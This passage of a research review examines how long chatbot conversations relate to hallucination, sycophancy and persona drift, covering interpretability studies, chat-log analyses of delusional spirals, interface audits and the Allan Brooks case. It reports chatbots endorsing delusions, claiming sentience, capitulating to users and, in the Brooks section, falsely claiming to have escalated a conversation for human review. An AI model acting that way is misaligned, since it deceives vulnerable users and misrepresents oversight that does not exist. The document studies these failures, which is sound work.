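Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, claim to have much stronger evidence that changes in a model's internal state lead to hallucination. They gave six small models questions designed to elicit common misconceptions and added a snippet of text in each of 15 rounds. In one version the snippets were relevant but contained subtle errors, and in the other they were misleading or off topic. At each round the researchers compared the model's activations and attention with those before the first snippet.

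The hallucination rate rose, but it started high and so had little room to increase. With relevant snippets, it went from between 78% and 90% after the first snippet to about 90% by the fifteenth. With the other snippets, it went from between 88% and 96% to 100%. The detector flags an answer that fails any of three tests. One test fails any answer containing a name, number or technical term that isn't in the reference answers, so a correct answer that added such a detail would count as a hallucination.

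Wei and colleagues also report that attention reaches a "locking" threshold, after which errors resist correction. Their evidence is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they use to measure change in attention, levels off at about 0.69 in every model. With natural logarithms, the maximum possible divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693. They compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a much longer one, and the divergence will approach its maximum as the longer prompt grows because most of its tokens have no counterpart in the shorter one. The procedure they describe does not include any attempt to correct an error.

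The activations don't show a steady drift either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with relevant snippets, their distance from the starting point fell from 0.155 to 0.115 over the 15 rounds. Two of the models have identical results in several rows, probably because of a copying error. The study describes its evidence as causal but includes no intervention, and it adds little to the experiments on length and planted errors.

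### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied persona drift, a gradual move away from the assistant character that a model was trained to play. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis as follows:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role to the same 240 questions.
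2. Another model removed replies that didn't stay in the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest.
3. They did the same for replies in the model's default character.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default average. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis.

This direction closely matches the main way the roles differ. Evaluators and consultants are near the assistant end in all three models, while bards, ghosts and tricksters are near the opposite end.

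Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said that Alibaba had developed it. The birthplace is a fabrication if read as the model's claim about itself, but the prompt had asked it to play a role.

Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code and drifted only slightly when helping with writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

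A model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on the latest user message, rather than on drift that builds up from turn to turn. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own processing moved them away. Because the user's message depends on the conversation so far, a long discussion can still lead a model far from its default.

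Besides drift, the researchers measured harmful replies. They assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Models that started further from the assistant end complied more often (correlation 0.39–0.52). The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies. The researchers didn't measure whether drifted models get more facts wrong.

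### Holding activations within their normal range

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift with activation capping. If *h* is the activations at a layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest score allowed, the new activations are

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5 and *v* has length 1. Capping then moves an activation that scores 3 along the axis until it scores 5, but doesn't change one that scores 7. It therefore has no effect while the model is behaving normally, whereas steering shifts the activations all the time.

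The best capping settings cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The tests weren't run late in a drifted conversation, so the knowledge and maths scores show only that capping doesn't damage ordinary answers, not whether it prevents hallucination after drift.

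The case studies are more relevant. In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." Given the same user messages with capping, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. This is good evidence that capping can make a model endorse a user's beliefs less, but such endorsement is sycophancy more than fabrication, and the researchers chose this conversation because it went wrong.

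### Drift in real coding sessions

Real coding conversations may be less stable than the simulated ones suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents, copied the context at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy. After hours of debugging, a model that would normally say it has no favourite programming language might answer "Python". They compared these answers with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference.

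On one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a 0-to-3 scale. The change was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Automatic summaries of the conversation didn't reset it. But in a larger test of Claude Sonnet 5 across the sessions, the average change was only 0.165 points, and five judges disagreed about its direction.

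These are measurements of behaviour, not activations, and Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the change by steering along the one axis they tested. The change may therefore be a different effect from the drift Lu and colleagues measured. Scores for replies to simple factual questions showed almost no change, but the scale rates a reply's manner, so the replies weren't necessarily correct. It also isn't clear that "I don't have preferences" is more accurate than stating a preference such as "Python".

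### Accuracy after a change of role

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured accuracy. They replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had written the assistant's side, then asked it yes-or-no questions. The model discusses its own consciousness in one script, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

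| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness script | After chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The chakra row is easier to interpret than the consciousness row, because the consciousness results depend on which answers the researchers counted as factual. Gemma got every chakra question wrong after a conversation in which it had apparently endorsed such claims, but it still answered nearly all the science questions correctly. Errors were mostly limited to the subject of the conversation, which is consistent with the small effect in the fixed-question control, although this evidence comes from two unusual scripts and one model.

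Scores from a factuality probe, which the researchers had fitted to general questions, changed in the same way during the conversation. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, although the probe still worked on science questions. In a script where two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected them. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to the role it has been playing, and the reversals make that more plausible than a lasting change in its stored knowledge.

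This is a serious problem for hallucination detectors that read activations, because a probe can generalize well to long runs of ordinary trivia and still fail in the kind of conversation where a user most needs it.

### Recognising a name

Some of the clearest causal evidence concerns whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't, such as those of unfamiliar athletes or films. Steering one way along these directions made a model refuse to answer questions about known subjects, and steering the other way made it invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

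This gives the guessing account a mechanism. A model has some internal signal for when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and if that signal wrongly marks a name as familiar, the model answers anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with a tool trained on the model before chat training, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. They infer that chat training used an existing signal.

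It also suggests how conversations could make fabrication worse. After a nonexistent experiment has come up in ten replies, it might start to register as familiar, and the model might then supply details it would not have given at the start. This is only a guess, but a researcher could test it by tracking the signal for an invented name as it recurs and checking how often the model responds that it doesn't know.

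### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for much smaller units, called neurons, each of which is one of many numbers in the middle of a layer. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then fitted a classifier to predict false answers using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand of those in the model.

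On new trivia questions, these neurons identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on questions about invented things in most models, reaching 96.7% accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, their accuracy was 43.1%, lower than that of random neurons.

When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up answers under pushback and comply with harmful requests. Weakening the neurons had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, which includes answering without knowledge. The link to compliance is causal, at least when the change is large, though in some models compliance went up and down instead of rising steadily. For ordinary factual errors,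 the evidence is that the neurons' activity predicts them. The researchers don't report how much weakening the neurons reduces these errors, and they say that simple suppression isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

The neurons also predicted hallucination in versions of the models with only pretraining, and later training changed these neurons little. This fits the theorem that pretraining produces errors. Preference training could still contribute to capitulation, since the researchers tested whether the neurons predicted hallucination in the pretrained versions, but not whether they made those versions agree with users.

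Later work casts doubt on how general the neurons are. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five small models on six subjects, including law, finance and flaws in code. Within a subject, the neurons ranked a random hallucination above a random correct answer 78% of the time. Across subjects the figure was 56%, little better than chance. Gao and colleagues tested transfer on biomedical questions, which resemble trivia in form. The particular neurons selected may also not be special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the selection method picks representatives from clusters of neurons that tend to activate together, but it leaves tests of switching off individual neurons to later work.

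### How a user's opinion displaces an answer

Experiments on sycophancy have gone further in separating knowledge from output. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared runs in which the user stated a wrong opinion with runs in which the user didn't. Patching activations from the runs without an opinion into the runs with one cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%. The reverse patch raised the sycophancy rate to 47%, even though the user had expressed no opinion. The important activations were in late layers, where the model's final answer forms.

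Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the opinion back to where it enters. They used three models with seven to nine billion parameters and kept only science questions that each model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. Patching one layer at a time, they measured

recovery = (gap after patching − gap with opinion) / (gap without opinion − gap with opinion)

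where the gap is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's. If the gap is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, a patch that brings it to 1 has a recovery of 3/6, or 50%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patches began to help from around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A user's opinion therefore arrives before retrieval and biases it. The researchers traced this bias to a small group of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Removing these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

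Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user objected in a second turn, and also when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Some of the other heads carried the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. This inference is less certain than the main result because it rests on patching and probes, without a test that removes those heads.

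These results help explain why, in the earlier experiments, pushback that named an answer had such a different effect from pushback that didn't. They also confirm that a model can give in on questions it can answer, because removing the opinion signal restores the right answer. But the researchers deliberately chose questions of that type, so the results don't show how common this is.

They also don't show why the heads behave this way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is probably a failure of a model's more general ability to use information from its context, in which it gives too much weight to the user's position. The opinion heads are as consistent with that explanation as with the idea that training rewarded agreement. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether the same heads respond to a wrong answer in a newspaper article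 and whether preference training strengthens them. Targeting specific heads may also not be possible for every form of sycophancy, because *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found forms that are easy to tell apart in the activations but have no dedicated set of heads.

### Which mechanisms have causal support

The best causal evidence is for the opinion heads and the signal for known names, where researchers changed a specific part of the model and got the predicted change in its answers. The Assistant Axis has similar support as a cause of changes in character and harmful replies, but its connection to factual errors is untested. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that steering individual features also moves a model between assistant and role-play. No intervention supports the geometric trap or attention locking, and none of the experiments here tests whether spreading attention over a longer text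 causes hallucination.

Nearly all the successful interventions took place within one or two turns, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An intervention that works on the first question could therefore fail, or do harm, on the thirtieth. A useful next experiment would be to remove the opinion heads at turn 2 and at turn 30, with the same question and objection, and test whether the model returns to the right answer both times.

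## Records of real conversations and audits of chatbots

The pushback experiments above run for at most 25 turns, usually with a program playing the user, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. Logs of those conversations record what models write in conditions that no experiment has reproduced, although nobody controlled the length, the history or the pressure. Audits are a compromise, because researchers script the user but can test the product that people use.

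### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group, the Human Line Project. Where the model was recorded, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for about 12%. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

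The researchers labelled the messages in four steps:

1. They read samples of the logs, listed 53 behaviours, and reduced these to 28 codes, each with a definition and examples. One code, for example, covers chatbot messages that claim or imply sentience.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted.
3. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes. The codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required a 9.
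4. To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages per code, ten that Gemini had marked as matches and ten at random. Three of them judged each message without seeing Gemini's verdict.

Gemini agreed with the majority of the researchers on 77.9% of these 560 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

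Chance agreement was about 48.9%, given how often each side said yes, so κ is 0.29/0.511, or 0.57. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure.

Gemini's mistakes were mostly matches that the researchers did not find. Among the 280 messages chosen at random, Gemini found a match in 49 and the researchers found one in 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high on average, but by amounts that vary widely between codes. The table gives the main rates for chatbot messages and shows how many of Gemini's matches the researchers confirmed in the check.

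| What the chatbot's message does | Share of its messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Uses themes of awakening, emergence or consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
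| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The sentience rate is fairly reliable, but the rate for grand significance might be closer to 12% than 37.5%. All the rates are averages that weight each person equally, so a log of 125 messages counts as much as one of 121,415.

Moore and colleagues also group the codes into categories. They found at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, although their introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. They describe summaries as the most common sign, but affirmation is far more common in their own counts. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. Stanford HAI's news article *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the material as "19 real conversations", which understates the number by a factor of 250.

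### What the codes have to do with hallucination

None of the 28 codes covers invented sources, quotations or events. The closest codes are those for endorsing a delusion, which requires apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and for misrepresenting abilities. In one log, the user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Agreeing that such an invention works is both hallucination and sycophancy, because neither the model's knowledge nor the conversation supports the claim.

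The 45% figure is not a hallucination rate, because the broader categories include much that isn't false. A summary of the user's message can be accurate, and a message about awakening may make no factual claim. The sentience code covers "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen" as well as outright claims of consciousness. The experiments with controlled prompts showed that such statements are hard to classify as true or false.

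A more basic limitation is that the sample can't be used to estimate how common these conversations are. People volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers then left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't identify what is distinctive about these conversations. GPT-4o might also have affirmed 65% of messages in ordinary conversations, such as ones about planning a new kitchen. Affirming people that often would still be a fault, but it wouldn't explain why these 19 conversations went wrong and others didn't.

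The logs also have gaps. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation and dropped hidden messages, such as system instructions.

### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, came before longer stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

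ln(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed)

and reported exp(β₁), the ratio of remaining lengths with and without the code. It was above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 when the chatbot claimed or implied sentience.

This is weak evidence that such messages keep people talking, because at a given fraction of a conversation, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 400-message conversation has 200. The equation therefore mostly shows that romantic messages and sentience claims occur in longer conversations. That could be because such messages prolong a conversation, because they take a long time to develop, or because people who treat a chatbot as a companion tend to stay in one chat. Moore and colleagues accept that the link could run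 in either direction.

They also suggest that safeguards may weaken over many turns, but the equation doesn't test this. A better test would compare how often the chatbot claims sentience early and late in the same conversation, after similar messages from the user.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral with a chatbot. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Late messages in these conversations therefore often differed from early ones in subject as well as position.

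### The chatbot's influence on itself

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same number of people and the same labels for delusions to ask what predicts the next delusional message. Their statistical model treats each one as a push that raises the odds of others and then fades. For a chatbot message, it has the form

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + push from the user's earlier messages + push from the chatbot's own earlier messages

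A matching equation covers the user's messages. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on itself was weaker at first but took 2.5 turns to halve, so the effects of successive messages could build up. On average across the logs, the chatbot's own earlier messages added 1.09 to its log-odds of endorsing a delusion, and the user's added 0.24. Adding 1.09 roughly triples the odds, which would raise a 7% chance to about 18%.

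This looks a lot like self-conditioning in real use. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own replies did more to sustain delusions than its response to the user. They caution that the model measures dependence over time, which is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate the effect. The statistical model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation. If delusional messages cluster in one chat because of its subject, the analysis can count the clustering as the chatbot influencing itself, much as similar questions inflated the persistence in Simhi and colleagues' trivia results. Gemini also had the three preceding messages as context when it labelled each one, so a delusional passage might have made it more likely to label the next message delusional.

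The chatbot's earlier messages also helped predict the user's later ones. This is consistent with the chatbot reinforcing people's beliefs, but the study included no diagnoses and didn't vary what the chatbot wrote, so it can't show that a chatbot caused anyone's illness.

### The same model through two interfaces

Most people use ChatGPT through its website or app, while researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send requests directly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two give the same results. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using each of 14 opening messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both interfaces.

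Five openings suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four covered subjects such as AI consciousness. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it. For the website conversations, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. The API conversations used the model versions that OpenAI provides to match those in ChatGPT.

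Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The score is the average total per turn. A reply with one mild compliment and two strong endorsements of a delusion would have a harmful total of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

| Behaviour | 4o, API | 4o, website | 5, API | 5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
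| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. ChatGPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but the difference in harmful behaviour was well within the margin of error for 14 conversations. On the website, ChatGPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of ChatGPT-4o's, though it still flattered more than it pushed back. Its sycophancy score is weighted by strength, so unless every instance was mild, there were fewer than the nearly one per turn that Kirgis and colleagues describe.

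The graders often disagreed about individual replies. Their scores correlated at 0.41 across all behaviours and at only 0.21 for sycophancy. The main comparisons came out the same with either grader, or with GPT-5 as the judge, which makes the large differences credible despite the disagreement.

### How behaviour changed over 20 turns

On the website, the two models reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns, then diverged in the second half. They suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most often at turn 4 and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly often until near the end. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed the user for five turns and recommended professional help, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly" after about turn 7.

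That resembles persona drift, but the audit didn't examine the models' activations. It also didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the simulated user's messages, which changed along with the model's. Even so, ChatGPT-5's results show that safeguards don't have to weaken over 20 turns.

The subject of the conversation also affected ChatGPT-4o's replies. On the website, its harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracies, but in only two of the five about mania or psychosis. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to draft a fictional memo from a whistleblower, then praised the result for reading like a real leak. The memo wasn't a hallucination, because the model had called it fictional, but a user might later forget that it was.

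ChatGPT-5 could also accept an impossible story while behaving well by the audit's standards. After it repeatedly recommended a crisis line, the simulated user claimed to have called, then to be in an ambulance, then in hospital, all while still typing replies. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

### Why the interface matters for laboratory results

OpenAI says the API versions match the ones in ChatGPT, but a website can add its own instructions, tools and safety filters. OpenAI has also said that it may send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens when someone requests GPT-4o through the API. They couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible.

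No simple correction would turn API results into website results, because the gap ran in opposite directions for the two models. The collapse rates in *SPINE*, for example, are not reliable estimates of the chance that a chatbot app will give in to its user. This problem matters less for experiments that compare two conditions through the same interface. If planted errors lower a model's accuracy through the API, they probably do so in the app too, unless something in the app counteracts them.

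Results for a model can also go out of date while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API tests with results from mid-August on the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but by October it showed much more protective behaviour than harmful. ChatGPT-4o's scores barely changed, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the difference. Laboratory results for commercial models therefore need to be reported with the date and interface as well as the model name.

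The website tests also had limits. They used temporary chats, which leave out the memory that carries information between a person's conversations, and their 20-turn conversations were short compared with the logs from real users.

### Allan Brooks and the false discovery

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had one of the longest conversations with ChatGPT that an outside expert has studied in full. In May 2025, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange lasted about three weeks and 300 hours.

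Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that ChatGPT's claims went well beyond mathematics. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the weaknesses to the US National Security Agency and other government bodies.

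The radio station WAER (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody replied to him. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real.

ChatGPT also made false claims about reporting the conversation. When Brooks told it that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, it replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally" and that OpenAI would take the matter seriously. He asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked about the status of the report a few hours later, it told him that there were now several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

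ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and couldn't see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Adler knew how the company's systems worked, but he told Nolan that ChatGPT's messages were convincing enough to make him wonder whether it had gained the ability since he left OpenAI.

These last claims are clearly fabrications, because they describe specific events that ChatGPT could not have caused or observed. They also differ from capitulation, because when Brooks questioned the claim, ChatGPT defended it with more invented detail instead of backing down. Its answers did suit his wish for someone at OpenAI to act.

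The discovery is harder to classify from the published excerpts. ChatGPT may have capitulated, first saying that the formula was wrong and then giving way when Brooks objected, or it may have praised the formula from the start, in which case its later claims may have grown out of that praise. By the end, the conversation was very long and full of ChatGPT's false statements, and Brooks was distressed, so every explanation covered so far could have contributed.

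Gemini's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because Brooks changed the model and left out most of the history at the same time. Someone could separate the two effects by giving the same summary of the formula to ChatGPT in a new chat and the full transcript to Gemini, using the versions from May 2025. Testing the escalation claim is simpler and only requires asking ChatGPT in a new chat to report itself to OpenAI. If it also claimed to have done so, the long history would not be needed to explain the fabrication.

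Other users have described similar claims. CBS News reports that ChatGPT told a man named Nicholls that he was teaching it empathy and had found a new method of training AI. He spent six months and his own money on the idea. His account and Brooks's reached the public because the conversations went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT invents discoveries.

### What companies have said and measured

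In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it after about a week because it flattered users too heavily. Kirgis and colleagues include this in their timeline of ChatGPT's development. Brooks's episode took place in May, after the withdrawal, so the update can't explain it, although the version that remained may have had a milder form of the same fault.

According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged later in 2025 that its safety features can degrade during longer chats. That statement is about safeguards, such as directing someone in distress to help, and doesn't establish that ChatGPT invents more facts in a long conversation. Anthropic's warning about context rot is more relevant to that question, but it includes no figures for real conversations.

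In August 2025, OpenAI also described plans for ChatGPT to point people to crisis services, and for human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. ChatGPT could not start this review at a user's request, although it had told Brooks that it could. OpenAI also began to encourage breaks during long sessions. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features, which directly addresses ChatGPT's false claim about escalation. He has also suggested nudging people to end long chats and start new ones. A new chat would not contain the earlier false statements unless the product's memory carried them over.

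Some changes did not reduce the risk. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying users who missed its personality. In October, chief executive Sam Altman announced a version that would behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that, and said the company could safely relax most of its mental health restrictions.

That month, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had reported 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Irina Raicu, of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes OpenAI's estimates in an article on chatbot psychosis.

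These figures measure signs of illness in conversations, not errors in ChatGPT's replies. They don't show whether ChatGPT agreed with a delusion, corrected it or suggested help, and they aren't broken down by conversation length. Some of these people would have been ill even without using a chatbot.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, discussed earlier, cover Claude's false claims about its own work, which are closer to the invented escalation. But those results come mostly from work tasks, not from personal conversations that last for weeks.

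To find out whether long conversations make ChatGPT less truthful, OpenAI could sample replies at turns 10, 100 and 1,000 and check the factual claims in each. As with *HALLUHARD*, it would also need to ask the same model the latest question in a new chat. Outside researchers can't sample ordinary users' conversations this way. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases, including borderline ones, with independent researchers. To answer this question, researchers would also need long conversations in which nothing went wrong.
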